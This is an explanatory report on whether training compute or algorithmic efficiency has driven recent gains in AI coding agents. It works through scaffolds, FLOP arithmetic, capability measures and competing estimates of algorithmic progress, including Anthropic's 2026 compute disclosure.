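# Algorithms or compute: what drives progress in AI agents, and how many actors can build them

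## What an agent is made of, and what the question asks

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web search, and reading the results. The best-known agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take a request in plain English, look through a project's files, change them and run the tests. Agents have improved very fast, and researchers disagree about what has driven the improvement. Developers can improve an agent by training the underlying model with more computation ("compute"), finding methods that get more out of the same compute, writing better software around the model, or using more compute each time the agent runs.

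The answer affects who can build these systems. If building a capable agent mainly requires a very large number of chips, few companies and states can do it, and governments can track the builders by tracking the chips. If it mainly requires know-how, the number of builders depends on how fast that know-how spreads, and regulators learn less from counting chips.

### How developers make an agent

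A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers set most of them in pretraining. They split a huge amount of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), have the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjust the parameters a little whenever the prediction is off. Pretraining loss, the usual gauge of success at this stage, measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text.

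A raw model continues documents but does not dependably do what a user asks. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that models learn to solve science problems and write code in this stage, among other things. Pretraining loss does not measure what they learn in this stage, so two models with the same loss can be very different agents. Many developers add further steps between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA (2026) reports pretraining a model on 20 trillion tokens, lengthening the text it can take in at once, and then combining reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked examples and with distillation, which means training on the outputs of other models.

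Even then the model only turns text into text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. Ordinary software around the model supplies those abilities, and engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reports that some authors use "scaffold" for what engineers assemble beforehand, such as instructions and tool definitions, and "harness" for the program that runs it all. The running program keeps rebuilding those instructions, which blurs the distinction, so "scaffold" can refer to both.

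In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven such systems and found the same seven parts in nearly all of them. The central part is a loop that alternates between the model and its tools. The other six are the connection to the model, the tools themselves, memory management, safety controls, coordination of sub-agents, and ways for users to add extensions. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system they studied, fits in about 100 lines of Python and has one tool, the command line. It scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size on a standard set of software repairs, but the scores come from different models and dates, so they cannot show how much the extra code helps.

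### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through OpenAI's scaffold. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to README.md, the file that introduces a software project. Codex first assembles a prompt containing definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Codex then sends the prompt to the model.

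The model's reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The reply is only text, so nothing has happened on the user's machine yet. Codex runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model can then produce the next call, such as one that writes the diagram. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, here a note that the diagram is in place, which Codex treats as the end of the job. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram lacks a bike shed, and the loop starts again with the whole history in the prompt.

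One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and every call resends the whole history so far. The total amount of text sent therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. The model's servers can store their work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, which keeps the growth in computation closer to proportional. The context window limits how many tokens a model can handle in one call, so when the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the same cycle, including the check for whether the history is too long, in Claude Code and in the open-source agent OpenClaw. All of this uses inference compute, the compute that a developer or customer uses to run a finished model.

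The model's parameters stay fixed throughout the job, so an agent can get better or worse while its model stays the same. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) makes this point about scaffold updates, which can change the available tools, how the agent handles its history or when it stops. But the model and scaffold are not independent. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, developers now use reinforcement learning to train models inside particular scaffolds. An experimenter who swaps scaffolds around a fixed model is therefore partly measuring how closely each scaffold resembles the one used in training.

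### Counting training compute

The unit for training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two decimal numbers. (FLOP per second, a different quantity, describes the speed of a chip.) For each token in pretraining, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameter costs about twice as much again, another 4. Hence the usual estimate:

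training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the rule by adding up the matrix multiplications in a transformer, the design behind most language models. The derivation leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. This causes little error when the training texts are short, but the error grows with their length.

Many recent models need a correction. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few "expert" subnetworks and leaves the rest idle. Compute then depends on the active parameters alone, and Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of published models, counts only those. NVIDIA's model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. With its 20 trillion tokens, pretraining took about

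6 × (55 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Using the total of 550 billion would give a figure ten times too high. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA's model is similar in total size but took five times the compute. Memory needs depend on the total number of parameters, because every expert has to be loaded, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. A model can therefore take fairly little compute to train and still need a lot of hardware to run.

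These calculations cover pretraining but not reinforcement learning, and they require numbers that many companies don't disclose. Outsiders can instead estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the chips' total running time by their top speed and by the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice. If they have to guess the number of chips, the result is also a guess. In a worked example from Epoch AI, 2,500 days of chip time at 125 trillion FLOP per second and 30% utilisation come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

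### Getting more from the same compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, define algorithmic progress as the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Better training methods count, and so does better data. Effective compute combines this with the raw quantity. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as a product, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is the efficiency gained since some reference year. With invented numbers:

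2024: 10^25 FLOP × 1 = 10^25 effective FLOP
2026: 3 × 10^25 FLOP × 4 = 1.2 × 10^26 effective FLOP

This developer has tripled its compute and made its methods four times as efficient, so effective compute has risen twelvefold. To divide the credit, researchers use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. Methods then account for 56% of the growth and compute for 44%. The same fourfold gain also means that the capability of 2024, which took 10^25 FLOP at the time, now takes a quarter of that. (For the real rate, Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no gain at all to fiftyfold a year.)

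The product is a simplification. It applies the same multiplier to training runs of every size, but some methods may help large runs more than small ones. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but did not have enough data to test it. The two factors are also not separate in practice, because developers use compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Finally, the product has no term for the scaffold or for spending at run time, so an analyst who knows only an agent's score and training compute will attribute gains from either to algorithms.

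### Two yardsticks for capability

Any statement about "the same capability" needs a way to measure capability. Single benchmarks, as researchers call standard tests for models, wear out: weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near 100%, and the test can rank only those in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, joins many benchmarks into one scale. In the method behind it, Ho and colleagues give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and look for the values that best fit the known scores under the formula

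score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above should score 73%, and three units above, 95%. Two models can thus have comparable ratings without ever having taken the same test, much as chess players can without having met. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

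ECI leaves out speed and price, and it reflects what its benchmarks cover, which is a lot of mathematics and little messy everyday work. A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their rating predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that tested different models with different scaffolds, which is a problem for anyone studying agents.

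Time horizon is a measure made for agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to carry out tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading this as the time an agent can work alone, because agents usually finish much faster than people do. An agent with a two-hour horizon can also have different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and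 had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, so the people in the comparison resemble new hires more than staff who know the project. Horizons also vary widely with the kind of work, and METR (2026) puts those for operating a computer by sight 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. It gives one model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's next round of results, which includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

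Equal proportional increases in time horizon differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR also chooses a suitable scaffold for each model it tests, so the horizon measures the two together, and a rise in it doesn't show whether the model or the scaffold improved.

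### Three questions in one

People who ask what drives progress in agents may be asking which input accounts for the gains so far, which input would add most if a developer put more into it now, or what a newcomer cannot get hold of. It is easy to answer one of these questions and draw conclusions about another.

Suppose a developer called Alder sells a coding agent. Over two years, Alder raised its training compute from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP and made its methods three times as efficient, while its scaffold hardly changed. Its effective compute grew thirtyfold, and about two thirds of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from compute.

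Alder now has a spare $50 million. Its next training run already costs $1 billion, so the money would buy 5% more compute, too little for customers to notice. But the scaffold wrongly discards test results whenever the history grows long. For the same money, Alder's engineers could fix this and raise the share of jobs the agent finishes from 50% to 60%, so more effort would add most in the scaffold.

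A newcomer, Birch, has rich investors. It can rent the chips, read about Alder's methods in published papers and copy the open-source scaffold. Birch's obstacle is data, because it cannot get Alder's records of two million coding sessions with paying customers, which Alder uses to make practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If Birch's country lost access to advanced chips, chips would become an obstacle too, but Alder's history and the best use of its $50 million would not change.

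So the shares of past progress that came from compute and algorithms do not settle whether only the rich can follow or anyone can. Even if most of it came from algorithms, Alder might have kept its methods secret, or finding new ones might take more chips than Birch can afford. Whitfill and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress. What Birch needs also depends on its target. With Alder's current methods, matching the model that Alder trained two years ago would take about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a thirtieth of what Alder used for its latest model.

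## How the shares of compute and algorithms are estimated

Alder's managers could work out how much of two years' progress came from compute and how much from better methods, because they knew how much compute each training run had taken and how far their methods had improved. Outsiders have to infer the gain in efficiency from benchmark scores, release dates and rough figures for training compute. Their estimates range from almost no gain to several hundredfold a year.

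### The share formula

If training compute grows by a factor *c* every year and efficiency by a factor *a*, the algorithms' share of the growth in effective compute is

share = ln *a* / (ln *a* + ln *c*).

Algorithms account for more than half of the growth whenever *a* is larger than *c*. For a historical value of *c*, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses an earlier finding that compute budgets doubled about every six months, which is fourfold a year. With *c* = 4, algorithms account for 44% of the growth if efficiency improves threefold a year, 56% if it improves sixfold, and 67% if it improves sixteenfold. Researchers have published estimates close to all three, so whether compute or algorithms contributed more depends on which estimate of *a* one accepts.

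The percentages understate the difference between these rates. The share attributed to algorithms is only 23 percentage points higher if efficiency rises sixteenfold each year than if it triples. But a developer who waits two years and then matches today's best model needs 1/256 of the original compute at the faster rate, compared with 1/9 at the slower one.

### How fast compute is growing now

The fourfold rate describes the past, and a current figure for the largest training runs is hard to find because AI companies usually keep their totals secret for competitive reasons, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes. The closest public measurements are of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the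 growth of total compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Companies also use those chips to serve customers and run experiments, so the compute in a single training run can grow faster or slower than the stock of chips.

Part of the historical growth in training compute came from running chips for longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that frontier training runs have lengthened by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that limit around 2027. Without further lengthening, fourfold annual growth in compute would drop to a little under threefold, unless developers add more chips to compensate.

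Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, thinks the compute used in training runs has recently grown even more slowly. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He gives no number, so the one in the last row below is invented.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Algorithms' share if *a* = 3 | if *a* = 6 | if *a* = 16 |
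|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (historical rate) | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| 2.5× (growth in chip sales) | 55% | 66% | 75% |
| 1.2× (invented, nearly flat) | 86% | 91% | 94% |

At the growth rate of chip sales, algorithms come out ahead in every column. If training runs have hardly grown, the choice of *a* barely affects the share, because compute has so little growth to claim. This also helps in judging opinions about the share. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at "perhaps around 60% or 80%" of overall AI progress. With compute growing fourfold a year, a 60% share requires an eightfold yearly gain in efficiency, which is believable. An 80% share would require a 256-fold gain, which is not. But if compute grows by half each year, about fivefold is enough for 80%. Anyone who holds the higher figure is probably assuming that training runs have stopped growing fast. (The essay also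 counts higher spending on data as a separate input, so the comparison is rough.)

### A scaling law with a time trend

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow. In its simplest form,

loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. The first term is the error that comes from having too small a model, the second the error from having too little data. (The full law has a third term for error that no model can remove. The researchers mostly left it out because their data could not pin it down, and checked that this made little difference.)

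The scaling law doesn't include time, so researchers replaced the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*, with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A billion parameters in 2020 are then equivalent to a larger number in 2016, and the fit determines how much larger. Since training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, the two trends can be combined into one for effective compute. To use invented numbers, if better methods double the value of each parameter every 24 months and the value of each token every 12, they double effective compute every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

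"Algorithmic progress in language models" fits its formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their scores on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. The compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency rose about 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold). The paper also tests about 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave a similar central estimate, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

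Projected over 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. By the share formula, compute accounts for 58% of the total. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory. They changed the inputs from their old values to their new ones, one at a time, recorded how much the predicted error fell at each step, and averaged each input's effect over every possible order. By this method, compute gets 60% to 95% of the credit and algorithms get 5% to 40%.

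That range is wide partly because it covers different pairs of models. The share from algorithms is about 19% between a 2012 network and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but 7% if the comparison starts from a 2018 model. The researchers found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after 2018. Their preferred explanation for the smaller share is that spending on compute rose sharply and outpaced algorithmic progress.

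The study's conclusion in favor of compute rests partly on weak evidence and assumptions. Developers tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The 22,000-fold saving is an extrapolation, since no saving in the dataset comes close to it. The formula also assumes that all developers in a given year are equally skilled. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result in either direction, and Ho concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his paper's estimate. If the richest developers also have the best methods, the fit attributes the gains from their skill to their budgets and underestimates algorithmic progress. If some developers spend heavily to make up for poor methods, the fit underestimates the effect of compute and overestimates that of algorithms.

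The 2024 figures also stop before the period that matters most for agents. They measure how well models predict text after pretraining and leave out reinforcement learning.

### The Rosetta Stone estimate

The same researcher's later study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, uses the combined capability scale on which Epoch AI based its index, so it can include reasoning and coding tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues assume that

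capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*.

Here *k* is how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, and *b* stands for the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises over time, newer models do better than older ones with the same compute.

To find *k*, the team needed models that differ in compute and in nothing else. They had enough data for three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, each with four models that Meta trained with one recipe at different sizes. The average was *k* = 0.168. With *k* fixed, they could work out *b* for every model with a known or estimated training compute, leaving out distilled models. Among models that set a new capability record, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with unchanged methods would have to multiply its compute by

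exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

to get the same improvement, hence the figure of sixfold a year.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, of which 0.297 would have happened at constant compute. Algorithms therefore account for about 54% of the rise, close to the 56% that the share formula gives for *a* = 6 and *c* = 4. The remaining 0.25 units imply that compute grew four- to fivefold a year in these data.

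So within a year or so of the first study, the larger share had shifted from compute to algorithms, but only by a few points, and the uncertainty is far larger than that. The estimate depends almost entirely on *k*, and the three LLaMA families give different values for it. LLaMA 2 gives *k* = 0.20 and an efficiency gain of fourfold a year. If compute also grows fourfold a year, the share of algorithms is 50%. LLaMA 3.1 gives *k* = 0.12 and a twentyfold gain, which raises the share to 68%. A low *k* means that extra compute improves performance only a little, so the method attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Their full range of efficiency gains, from none to fiftyfold a year, puts the share between zero and 74%.

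The result also depends on which models count as the frontier. If we follow the models with the highest *b* (the most efficient ones) at each date instead of the most capable, the same calculation gives ninefold a year, with estimates from threefold to fortyfold.

Ho's review of this literature found estimates of algorithmic progress with error bars spanning 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. A simple check that avoids most of the statistics is to compare GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which came five years later, took about as much compute to train, and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The relation between compute and MMLU scores in older GPT models can be used to estimate how much compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to reach the newer score, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho's own best guess, counting post-training, is tenfold a year, with an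 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next.

Several well-known estimates cluster around three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement shouldn't be reassuring. Of three estimates it lists, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one. The essay attributes the fall in running costs mostly to distilling large models into small ones, which is a different process from the one that lowers training costs, so the training and running estimates don't confirm each other.

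### The catch-up estimate

A much higher estimate came at the end of 2025 from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model's performance falls.

The method starts with a level of capability and the first model that reached it. It then adds each later model that matched or exceeded that level with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so. On a graph of compute against time, the slope of a line through these models is the rate of catch-up progress at that level. The analysis repeats this for many levels, using models from 2023 to 2025, compute estimates from Epoch AI, and capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

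The levels give different slopes, so the result depends on how one combines them. The median is sixteenfold a year. A weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgment, is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about sixtyfold, which means the compute needed halves every two months. The post's title uses this higher figure. For the following year, the post forecasts about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

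A commenter on the full version of the post objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, and also Grok 4 where the analysis includes it. Many people in the field believe the developers of these models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training. The commenter expects that the method would give about the same answer as earlier studies if these models were left out.

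A hypothetical example shows how one wasteful model can have this effect. Suppose a company reaches some level of capability with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, when its best competitor could have done it with 10^26. A year later, another developer reaches the same level with 10^25. The measured compute requirement falls fortyfold, but methods improved only tenfold, and the other factor of four is the first company's waste. Each line has only a handful of points, so a single case like this can determine the slope.

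The commenter grants that developers who come after a model like Grok 3 can match it with far less compute, and suggests that the post report two findings instead of one. This seems right. An estimate of how soon a smaller company could match Grok 3 should include the wasteful models, because the follower needs less compute whatever the reason. The wasteful models should be excluded when estimating how much of the progress at the frontier came from better methods, since eliminating waste does not advance the frontier.

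### Why catching up is faster than leading

Even with perfect data, the two rates would differ. A company that wants to be first has reason to use compute freely, because a run that used less might take months of extra research. Its followers know that the goal is reachable and can take longer to improve efficiency. They can also train on the leader's outputs (distillation). Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models because the training compute of a distilled model leaves out the compute that the teacher model's developer used.

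Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so they reach a given score with less training compute but more inference compute. It is fair to call this algorithmic progress, as the transformer was, but measures of training compute do not include the compute that has moved to inference. Later developers have also had longer to tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and more test questions have leaked into training data. Both raise scores without a matching gain in ability, which makes catching up look easier than it is.

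Finally, the size of an efficiency gain can depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Switching to a mixture-of-experts design might cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Tests on small runs would then show almost no progress, while tests on large runs would show a lot. Both results would be correct, so there would be no single value of *a* to put into the share formula. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute may also gain less from the leader's newest methods, because its runs are smaller.

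MIRI's sixtyfold figure describes followers, while the fourfold growth in frontier compute describes leaders, so it is a mistake to combine them and conclude that algorithms drove 75% of progress.

### What Anthropic disclosed

The estimates so far cover models up to 2025, and the shares may have changed since. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses losses that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on text from its own codebase. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs, better methods or better data could each produce such a change, and the losses alone don't show how much each contributed.

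On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that outsiders tend to overestimate the compute behind Claude. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took much less. Kaplan published the company's pretraining losses on the same day. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has been fast enough in recent years to dominate the growth in capability. He thought it possible that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it.

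Anthropic's statement is the best evidence yet that algorithms have lately contributed more than compute, because Anthropic knows its own totals and everyone else has to guess. But the company gave no total for any individual model, and "most" leaves room for exceptions, which could be the largest and strongest models. In the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, points out that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26.

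An upper limit on compute for one year also does not show how fast compute grew. Suppose, using invented figures throughout, that a frontier Claude model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2026 and that algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold each year. If the model's predecessor two years before took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, compute grew by a third each year and algorithms would get 86% of the credit. If the predecessor took 10^25 FLOP, compute tripled each year and the share would be 62%. Choosing between these estimates requires the predecessor's total.

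How Anthropic counts compute is also mostly unknown. backslashN reports that McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training. He did not explain whether they include the compute used to generate synthetic data or to train an older model that a new one starts from. Two runs with equal totals can also take very different amounts of chip time, because chips can multiply 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but each multiplication counts as one FLOP either way. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 points out in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) that Anthropic also did not publish which methods it used in each model or how much each helped.

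It is also unclear how far the result applies to other companies. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but according to IT之家, he acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their figures. If he is right, algorithms could account for a larger share at Anthropic than elsewhere.

### What errors in the compute estimates do to the results

The disclosure casts doubt on the outside estimates of training compute, and most of the figures above depend on them. Nesov's own revision shows how such an estimate can go wrong. He had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, working partly from what Anthropic would have to spend to run them at a plausible profit. That guess assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the announcement he changed both assumptions, to about 450 billion and 60. The rule from the previous section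 then gives:

old guess: 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
new guess: 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Two moderate changes, a smaller model and fewer tokens per parameter, cut the total fourfold because their effects multiply. The new figure is still a guess, which he adjusted to fit what Anthropic had said.

Errors in estimating compute distort the growth rates only if they change over time. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute fourfold, the growth rates stay the same. But the error can easily change, since companies used to publish their models' sizes and now mostly don't. Suppose analysts estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year (*a* = 6) and compute grows fourfold (*c* = 4), then learn that they overestimated the newest models' compute fourfold while getting that of models from two years earlier right. Compute really grew only twofold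 a year. The capability scores haven't changed, so algorithms must have improved faster than estimated, and *a* becomes 12. Effective compute still grows 24-fold a year, but the algorithms' share of that growth rises from 56% to 78%.

The Rosetta Stone estimate is vulnerable to this error. Meta published the compute of the LLaMA models that determine *k*, but only outside estimates exist for many of the frontier models that determine the trend in *b*. If these are too high for recent models, as McCandlish says they are for Claude, the estimate of sixfold a year is too low. The 2024 study is less vulnerable because it used only models with known parameter counts and amounts of data, but this excluded every developer that did not disclose those numbers.

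Analysts will overestimate catch-up progress if they overestimate the compute of the first model to reach a given level, and underestimate it if they overestimate the compute of a follower. If the two models are a year apart, a fourfold overestimate for the first turns a true rate of 16-fold a year into 64-fold, which is about the gap between MIRI's median and headline estimates.

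## Where gains in training efficiency came from

Researchers can find out which changes made training more efficient by removing particular methods from a model, retraining it and measuring how much more compute it then needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for methods that developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. They traced most of the efficiency gain to two changes, both of which save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

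### Removing methods one at a time

The team began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and recorded how much compute each version took to reach the same loss. The biggest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from normalization, a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range. Modern models apply it before each layer's main calculation, rather than after it as older models did. Replacing plain stochastic gradient descent with AdamW, long the standard optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text), saved a factor of 1.67. A newer way of encoding each token's position saved a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function saved 1.17.

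These savings overlap, so multiplying the figures reported in separate papers gives too large a total. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back into the model at once, it needed only 1.33 times as much compute, while multiplying the separate results had predicted 3.55. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Together, all the changes between the two saved a factor of 7.9, against a predicted 21.7. They compare putting an old component into a modern model to putting a Model T's engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T.

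The estimated total gain in training efficiency was less than 100-fold, even with generous allowances for better data and other untested methods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for the same period.

### Gains that grow with the training run

To explain the gap, the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute. They assumed that a loss of 1.9 was unavoidable. The remaining loss followed

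LSTM: 39.7 × *C*^−0.067
transformer: 86.2 × *C*^−0.093

where *C* is training compute in FLOP. Ten times more compute cuts the LSTM's remaining loss by 14% and the transformer's by 19%, so the transformer's advantage widens as runs grow. At the loss used in the first experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower loss it needed 29 times as much, and at the compute levels of 2017 the curves imply 77 times.

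The transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its benefit grows with the size of the training run. The benefit of the smaller changes stays roughly constant, because the modern transformer and the version with four old components had almost the same slope.

The second big change concerned how to divide compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of any extra compute into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derived the loss that each rule should give. Above an unavoidable loss of 1.69, the curves are

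2020 rule: 28,738 / *C*^0.2482 + 20.34 / *C*^0.0756
2022 rule: (5.4 × 10^19 / *C*)^0.154

The table applies these formulas to three sizes of training run. The last column gives the factor by which the 2022 rule reduces the compute needed to match a model built under the 2020 rule.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Model under the 2020 rule | Model under the 2022 rule | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.65 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
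| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5.2 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 117 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 46× |

At 10^20 FLOP, the remaining loss is 0.94 under the 2020 rule and 0.91 under the 2022 rule, a difference that a fifth more compute makes up. In very large runs, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by only about 16% under the 2020 rule, compared with 30% under the 2022 rule. By 10^25 FLOP, the losses are 0.28 and 0.15, and closing that gap takes an enormous amount of compute because loss falls so slowly under the 2020 rule.

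The 46-fold figure probably overstates the gain from the newer rule. The older rule would have called for a model with about 25 parameters per token of text, and developers might have noticed the problem long before building one. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers followed.

For 2023, they assume a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that size, the switch to the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, the 2022 rule by a further 3.7, and everything else by 2.6, which multiply to about 3,360. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only about twentyfold, less than the 32-fold gain they expect from ten years of Moore's law, the historical trend in chips.

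Credit for progress is hard to divide between compute and algorithms, because much of the measured algorithmic progress would not have appeared if developers had adopted the transformer but then stopped enlarging their training runs.

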